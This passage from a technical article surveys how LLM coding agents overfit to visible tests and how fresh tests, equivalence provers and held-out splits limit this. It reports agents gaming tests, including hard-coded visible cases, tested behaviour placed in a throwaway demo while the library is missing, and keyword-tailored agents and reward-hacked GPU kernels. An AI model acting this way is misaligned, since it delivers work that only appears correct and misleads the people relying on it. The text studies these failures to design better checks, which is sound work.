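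The increase for the compiler is more surprising, because adding harder visible tests should have reduced the gap in the same way. But with AIDE, the gap on this task ranged from 0 to 99 points across individual runs, with a median of 55, so a 25-point change could be due to chance unless it is an average over many runs.

### What models learn from tests in the prompt

*Artificial or Just Artful?* tested the effect of visible tests without any loop. Five fairly small models wrote solutions to 148 difficult Python exercises, with all, half or none of the tests in the prompt. Some prompts also told the model not to use the tests to write its code. Grading always used the full set of tests.

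| Tests in the prompt | Pass@1 across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% to 24.4% |
| Half | 29.1% to 42.6% |
| Half, with an instruction not to use them | 27.0% to 40.5% |
| All | 37.2% to 54.7% |
| All, with an instruction not to use them | 37.8% to 56.8% |

The instruction barely changed the pass rates, so telling a model to ignore the tests in its prompt does not reliably prevent overfitting.

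Yet the results with half the tests are encouraging. A solution counted only if it also passed the other half, so the additional solutions worked on tests the model hadn't seen. *Artificial or Just Artful?* found no overfitting to weak tests, although the tests in this collection are unusually thorough.

Tests can also give the model information that the task description leaves out. One exercise asked for a program that reads data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, models wrote code that took an ordinary file path. The tests used addresses beginning with `file://`, and models given those tests wrote code that handled only that form. This code was right for the benchmark but would fail for a user who typed an ordinary path.

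### Overfitted or unfinished?

SpecBench's gap can come from code that fits the visible tests, such as a lookup table, which a stricter check can reject. It can also come from the greater difficulty of combining features, which can leave a database unfinished and in need of more programming.

Zhao and colleagues examined several of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. It was much more common for features to work only separately and miss edge cases. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It had separate code for each type of operation, and the code for grouping rows didn't recognize columns from a joined table. A human programmer who built the features one at a time could easily have made the same mistake.

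SpecBench also ran its tests on a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a different test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Overfitting to the visible tests can't explain this gap, because nobody used them to develop the compiler.

Nearly all of that gap came from the compiler accepting invalid C programs when it should have reported an error. The test suite used to develop it contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues treat this as another case of optimizing for the tests, which is a reasonable description of that earlier development. But 61 of SpecBench's 299 held-out compiler tests check for such errors, while its visible tests cover features of valid programs. So part of the gap on this task comes from a requirement that the visible tests don't cover, and a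 compiler could have that gap without any attempt to game them.

*Building to the Test* (2026) compared what agents built with and without tests in the loop when asked for a software library. Without the tests, the agents left the library incomplete. With them, the agents passed the tests by putting the tested behavior into a throwaway demo, while the library itself was unused or missing.

### Held-out cases from the same pool

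*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes 25 tasks in which a coding agent builds, extends or improves another AI agent. In five of them, the visible and held-out cases come from the same pool, so harder held-out tests can't explain a gap between visible and held-out scores.

Ten of the other tasks ask for a new agent, for example one that translates scientific PDFs. The builder can try its work on two visible cases and submit up to ten versions. Six held-out cases also test written requirements that the visible cases don't cover. In 11 of the 50 runs, the builder finished with a visible score of at least 90 out of 100, but the agents it built in those runs averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of those agents had its two visible cases hard-coded.

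Many of the failures on these ten tasks were more basic than overfitting. Across the held-out runs that left a record, 58% crashed, timed out or otherwise produced no valid result. Visible cases also did a lot of good. On two of the tasks, Wang and colleagues varied how many the builder received, with three runs for each setting:

| Visible cases | PDF translation, held-out score | Slide generation, held-out score |
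|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 15.2 |

Having two cases rather than none clearly helps. The drop in slide scores with four cases is less certain, because repeated runs of the same setting often gave very different results.

In the five tasks with a shared pool, the builder starts with a working agent and tries to raise its score. The builder gets 10 to 50 visible cases and five rounds, and the version with the best visible score is then scored on the held-out cases. Over 25 runs, the average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. In nine runs, the visible score rose while the held-out score fell.

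Wang and colleagues found code or instructions tailored to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. Luck in choosing the best version also contributed, as it does with noisy timings. In 19 runs, the winning version solved at most one more case than the runner-up, and in eight of those the two tied.

The clearest example of tailoring to the visible tasks comes from PinchBench, a set of office and programming tasks. Two DeepSeek models wrote agents that looked for keywords in a task and then followed instructions prepared for the types of task in the visible set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agent gained 59.4 points on the visible tasks and lost 15.1 on the held-out ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agent gained 8.1 points on the visible tasks and lost 15.2 on the held-out ones.

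Scores on this benchmark are very noisy. When Wang and colleagues remeasured the same starting agent in different runs, its score on the held-out tasks ranged from 21.3 to 67.7. Comparing the agents task by task gives a better idea of whether the losses were real. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version did better than the starting agent on six held-out tasks and worse on 20, which is unlikely to be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's version did better on seven and worse on 17, which is weaker evidence of a real loss.

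## Fresh tests, equivalence checks and tests kept out of the loop

An optimization loop starts from a slow program that is already correct, so it can run that program on any valid input and use the output as the expected answer. Adding a new test therefore takes little more time than running the program. A loop that repairs bugs has no working program to run, so a person or a model has to work out the right answer for every new test.

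The expected answers come from the slow program, so if it has a bug, a faster version that copies the bug will pass and one that fixes it will fail. This is usually acceptable for optimization, which aims to keep the answers the same.

### Letting the slow program supply the answers

Ye, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *A Problem-Oriented Perspective and Anchor Verification for Code Optimization*, use the slow program in this way. Their method, anchor verification, has three stages:

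1. A model explains what the slow program does and writes three inputs, which should cover boundary cases and as much of the code as possible.
2. The loop runs the slow program on these inputs. It discards any input in the wrong format and records the other outputs as the expected answers.
3. The loop runs the optimized program on the same inputs. If it fails, the model receives the test and the error and writes a correction.

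The evaluation used 978 C++ contest programs from 41 problems. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, trained on pairs of slow and fast solutions, first rewrote each program, and 61.55% of its rewrites were correct. Another model then had one round to correct the rewrites. The table shows the percentage correct after that round, according to the benchmark's own tests. "Predicted answers" means the model wrote the expected outputs itself, without running the slow program.

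| Correcting model | Explaining the code, no tests | Tests with predicted answers | Anchor verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B Instruct | 61.14 | 65.95 | 67.28 |
| GPT-4o | 63.60 | 68.61 | 71.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.64 | 69.53 | 74.54 |

With DeepSeek-V3, the average speedup also rose, from 5.22× to 6.08×, entirely because more programs were correct. Incorrect programs count as 1.0× in this average, so the correct ones averaged about 7.9× before the corrections and 7.8× after.

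The method does better than predicted answers partly because it splits the work into two steps. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the inputs first and predicted the outputs separately, 70.86% of the programs were correct, although about 16% of the predicted outputs were wrong. Running the slow program to get the outputs instead raised the share of correct programs to 74.54%, or about 36 more programs.

Anchor verification also improved with more rounds, reaching 77.81% after three and 79.24% after five, while tests with predicted answers reached only 71.57% after five. In a separate Python experiment, where the first rewrites were much better, one round of anchor verification raised correctness from 89.27% to 95.35%.

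These are good results for three tests per program, but as far as Ye and colleagues describe the method, every round uses the same three, which makes them visible tests. Three random tests would usually miss an error that affects 5% of inputs. Ye and colleagues don't report how many of the failing programs had passed their generated tests, so the overfitting rate is unknown. Of the 100 failures they classified, 16 programs didn't compile and 31 had input or output in the wrong format, which almost any test would reveal. The other 53 compiled but computed the wrong thing, and only these are likely candidates for overfitting.

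Running more tests would have added little time, since the slow program and the optimized one each took an average of 0.22 seconds to run. Testing was slow mainly because the model wrote each input directly. Writing the inputs took it 7.24 seconds on average, and correcting a program took 15.16 seconds.

### Writing a program that generates inputs

*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which provides a dataset of tests for programming contest problems, avoids that drawback by asking the model for a program that generates inputs. For each problem, the model first lists the input constraints and the mistakes a programmer might make, such as integer overflow. It then writes a generator with adjustable settings, such as input size, and a list of commands that run it with different settings. A reference solution supplies the expected outputs.

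The loop then checks the tests by running them on contest submissions already known to be right or wrong. A test may be wrong if a correct submission fails it, and the tests have a gap if an incorrect submission passes them all. The model receives these cases along with any error messages and edits the generator or its commands. This repeats until the tests are accurate enough or the loop reaches its limit on rounds.

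Over about 11 million submissions, the finished tests accepted 89.37% of the correct ones and rejected 90.89% of the incorrect ones. These rates may be a little high, because Cai and colleagues measured them on the entire pool of submissions, which presumably includes those that guided the revisions. Even at these rates, if 60% of a loop's candidates were correct, about 6% of those that passed would be wrong, and the tests would reject about one correct candidate in ten. A model's shortcuts may also be harder to catch than the mistakes of human contestants.

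A refinement loop could check its own generator the same way, using the original program as the known correct solution and the candidates it has already rejected as the incorrect ones.

Generators can also produce inputs that the task doesn't allow. Cai and colleagues describe earlier systems, including CodeContests+, that add a validator, a program that checks each input against the task's rules. In the summing task, a validator would exclude *n* = −3, where the slow loop and the formula disagree.

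### What random inputs miss

Thousands of random tests can still miss an obvious bug. For the binary search that fails on unsorted lists, suppose a generator picks ten random numbers between 1 and 1,000,000 for the list and another for the target. The lists are almost never sorted, but the target is in the list only about once in 100,000 tests. When it is absent, the binary search correctly returns −1, so 3,000 such tests have only about a 2% chance of exposing the bug.

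Taking the target from the list in half the tests fixes this. The binary search then fails on about a third of all tests, and ten tests will expose the bug 98% of the time. The generator would still rarely produce a list with duplicates, because two of ten random numbers from such a large range are seldom equal. Someone has to think to include duplicates, along with empty lists and lists with one element.

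The test generator also needs to produce large enough inputs. The 32-bit summing formula fails only when n is 46,341 or more, so a generator that stops at 1,000 will never find the error. One that picks n evenly from the range up to 65,535 would find it in 29% of tests. For GPU kernels, the generator should vary the shape of the input too, as Sarkar's checker does.

Large inputs are hard to test on because the slow program has to supply the correct answers. Ye and colleagues suggest discarding any input on which it exceeds a time limit. This limits testing time but removes the inputs that are often the reason for optimizing. One alternative is to run the slow program on some large inputs overnight, since it needs to answer each only once. Another is to check the output directly. For example, confirming that a sorted list is in order and contains the right elements is much faster than running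 a slow sorting program.

### What 3,000 passed tests prove

Suppose the loop has finished and its program passes *n* new random tests. Setting the earlier formula for the chance of passing equal to 5% gives the largest error share *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

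| New tests, all passed | Exact limit on *p* | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% |

With 95% confidence, a program that passes 3,000 new tests is wrong on less than 0.1% of inputs. That may not be good enough for a service that calls the program a million times a day, since it could still get nearly 1,000 wrong answers a day.

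The limit applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the tests. The faulty binary search is wrong on about 0.0007% of the inputs from the first generator above, so a limit of 0.1% would be correct. But a user who searched unsorted lists of ten different numbers, always for a number in the list, would get a wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

Reserving some of the tests for each kind of input that matters can reduce this problem. If 300 of the 3,000 tests use lists with duplicates, passing all 300 limits the error rate on such lists to about 1%. Whoever writes the test generator still has to know which kinds of input matter.

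Like the earlier guarantee, this one assumes that the tests did not influence the program. If the program fails a final test and the loop uses that test as feedback, the revised program needs a new set of tests for its final check. A new set is easy to generate when a slow program can supply the answers.

Repeated final checks also give incorrect programs more chances to pass. A program that is wrong on more than 0.1% of inputs has up to a 5% chance of passing each check of 3,000 tests, so over three checks the chance of accepting such a program rises to as much as 15%. To keep the total at 5%, each check needs ln(3/0.05)/0.001 ≈ 4,100 tests.

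### Proving that two programs agree

For some code, a prover can check every possible input instead of a sample. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, an optimizer that includes such a check and uses no language model. STOKE makes random changes to a short sequence of machine instructions and scores each candidate on its estimated speed and on how many bits of its output differ from the original's.

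By default, STOKE generates 32 random tests and gets the expected outputs by running the original code, much as anchor verification does. Candidates that match on every test go to a prover, which translates the candidate and the original into logical formulas and looks for a starting state from which they would produce different results. If none exists, the programs are equivalent. Otherwise, the counterexample becomes a new test that every later candidate has to pass.

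For example, suppose the original code returns 1 if *x* + 1 is greater than *x*, and 0 otherwise, where *x* is a signed 32-bit integer. A candidate that always returns 1 gives the same answer unless *x* is 2,147,483,647, the largest possible value, because adding 1 to it wraps around to the most negative number. A random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of picking that value, so the candidate would almost certainly pass 32 or even 3,000 random tests. A prover can work out the exception from the rules of the arithmetic.

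STOKE uses tests because proofs are slow. It could run just under 500,000 tests per second, but its prover could make well under 100 comparisons per second. Schkufza and colleagues report that in practice the tests predicted correctness well after only a few failed proofs. At the end, STOKE took the candidates with scores close to the best, timed them on real hardware and returned the fastest. Its version of a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library ran 1.6 times as fast as the one a standard compiler produced at its highest optimization setting.

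Such proofs cover much less than language models can rewrite:

- **Loops.** STOKE compares only loop-free code. In a program with loops, it optimizes the stretches between them, so it couldn't check whether a binary search can replace a linear one. Other tools follow loops up to a set number of steps, but that leaves longer runs unchecked.
- **Memory.** The prover has to allow for any two memory accesses referring to the same address, and 100 accesses make 4,950 pairs. To keep this manageable, STOKE assumes that the program addresses its stack (the memory for local variables) in one simple way.
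- **Multiplication and division.** For 64-bit numbers, the prover knows only that the same operation on the same inputs gives the same result. It may therefore fail to recognize that multiplying by 2 is the same as adding a number to itself.
- **Floating-point numbers.** STOKE's formulas describe exact operations on bits, but exact equality is often the wrong standard for rounded numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A kernel that adds numbers in a different order can be acceptable without being equivalent.
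- **Size.** The rewrites in these experiments had at most 50 instructions.

A prover is therefore most useful for small pieces of integer code inside a larger program. A new algorithm usually has to be checked mostly by testing.

### Three sets of tests

A loop can use different tests for revising programs, choosing among them and checking the result. The revision tests provide the error messages and profiles in the prompt. The loop uses the selection tests, which the model never sees, to decide which candidate to keep. The final tests are run only after the search is over.

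A lookup table built from the revision tests would fail the selection tests, so the loop wouldn't keep it. But the selection tests also gradually become less reliable as the loop reuses them, so only the final tests can give an unbiased measure of the chosen program.

Machine-learning competitions have long had the same problem. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, splits its test data into one part for the public leaderboard during the competition and another for the final ranking. Participants can still fit their entries to the public part, so Kaggle limits how often they may submit and, to some extent, how precise the published scores are.

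### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt propose a rule that gives participants less to fit. The Ladder compares each new error rate with the best one reported so far. If the new rate is lower by more than a set margin, the Ladder reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old figure. Here is an invented example with 1,000 selection tests and a margin of two percentage points:

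| Candidate | Tests failed | Error rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20.0% | 20% |
| 2 | 191 | 19.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 173 | 17.3% | 18% |
| 4 | 165 | 16.5% | 18% |
| 5 | 151 | 15.1% | 16% |

The second candidate may be slightly better than the first, or it may have been lucky on nine tests. The model gets no new information in either case, so it can't build on small accidental gains. After the first report, the reported figure can change at most about 50 times with this margin, however many candidates the model submits. This keeps the number of possible feedback sequences small enough for Dwork and colleagues' counting argument to give a useful limit.

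For *k* submissions, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with √*k*, while the Ladder's grows only with the cube root of log *k*. When Blum and Hardt deliberately attacked both, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. On real entries to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, the two produced nearly the same ranking, but the participants had overfitted very little.

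For 100 candidates, a margin of ten points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 5,200 tests to guarantee that the reported error rate is within 20 points of the truth. The rule may work much better in practice, but a few hundred selection tests are too few for the guarantee to apply.

Running several searches against the same selection tests weakens the protection further. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of tests needed under the Ladder grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Ten parallel searches that each receive their own reports resemble one participant with ten accounts.

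An optimization loop can apply the same idea to speed by reporting a new best program only if it passes every selection test and beats the old one by, say, 5%. Blum and Hardt's proof doesn't cover this use, but the margin also filters out many false records caused by timing noise. The rule limits only what the loop reports, so the loop can still explore slower candidates, as looser acceptance rules allow.

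### A frozen split with parallel gains

Two studies from 2026 kept some of their tests or scores separate throughout a search. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a loop that rewrites a model's instructions for reviewing contracts. He split 100 cases into 81 for training and 19 held out, and kept that split for the whole run. The models in the loop saw only training cases. After each round, the system recorded the overall pass rate on the held-out cases but no details of the failures.

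The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out ones. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the gains amount to only nine of the 81 training cases and two of the 19 held-out ones. Rerunning an unchanged set typically changed its result by up to one case, so a gain of two is only slightly more than the usual variation. The result is compatible with good generalization, but also with much less improvement on new cases than on the training cases.

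The result also comes from a single run on prompts, and a language model graded the answers. It may not carry over to code, which is easier to grade but can contain a lookup table or a special case for one input shape.

### Different scores for the two loops

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used separate scores for two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent improves code for a task and sees a public score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the first agent's own code and keeps the rewrite if it leads to better private scores. The inner agent therefore can't optimize directly for the private scores used to select it.

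The outer loop produced 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven. To test for reward hacking, the researchers used GPU kernels, a kind of task the search had not included. They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and an AI model that uses it. A kernel counted as a hack if it was more than 1.02 times as fast by itself but either crashed in training or kept less than half of that speedup there. The hack rate fell from 55% (21 combinations) with the original agent to 39% with an intermediate version and 32% (12 combinations) with the final one. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years had a rate of 39%.

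The study had no comparison run in which both loops used the same score, so it can't show that using separate scores caused the drop. Srikanth and colleagues also say they can't tell which rewrites were responsible. One change added a permanent reminder that a hidden test would decide the score and that robust solutions were preferable. The reminder may have helped, though neither instructions to ignore the tests nor retrospection worked reliably in the earlier studies.

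The measure has the same weaknesses as the one in Zhao and colleagues' study of 100-step searches, which came from the same company. It can count a sound kernel as a hack, and the rate falls if an agent produces fewer kernels that are faster by themselves. The study doesn't report how many such kernels the agents produced.

The outer loop used the private scores to choose among 100 agents, so a fair final check required other tasks. Srikanth and colleagues ran the chosen agents on four benchmarks that had not influenced the search. On ALE-Bench's programming contests, the average private score rose from 1,536 to 1,790, compared with 1,511 for the engineers' agent. Whatever caused the fall in hacking, the gains were therefore not limited to the tasks used for selection.

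### A procedure for one program

The following procedure combines these methods for a loop that writes one candidate per round. The test counts come from the formulas above, and the other settings are reasonable starting points. The full procedure hasn't been tested.

1. **Define the inputs.** Write down which inputs the program has to accept, then write a generator and a validator. Reserve fixed shares of the tests for ordinary inputs, known corner cases and large sizes.

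2. **Create two sets of tests.** Generate 20 revision tests and 300 selection tests, and run the original program to get the answers. Keep the selection tests out of the prompt.

3. **Revise.** Show the model the results of the revision tests and a profile from a realistically large input. If a candidate passes all 20, run the 300 selection tests and tell the model only whether it passed them all. Over ten rounds, this feedback can take at most 2¹⁰ different forms. By the earlier formula, a program that passes is then wrong on at most 3.3% of inputs, with 95% confidence.

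4. **Time each passing candidate against the current best.** Use separate inputs of several sizes and alternate between the two programs, timing each ten times. Replace the best program only if the new one is at least 5% faster. If single timings vary by 5%, an equally fast program will meet this standard only about 1% of the time.

5. **Stop the search.** End it after ten rounds, or after three in a row without a new best. In EffiLearner's results, most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

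6. **Time the winner again.** Discard the timings from the search and compare the winner with the original program on new inputs, with 60 timings each. Keep the original if the winner isn't clearly faster at the sizes that matter to users.

7. **Run the final tests.** Generate 4,100 new tests and use an equivalence checker on any changed code that is short enough and free of loops. If the program passes, use it. If it fails, add the failing input to the revision tests and allow three more rounds, then repeat steps 6 and 7 with new inputs. After a third failed check, stop and keep the original program.
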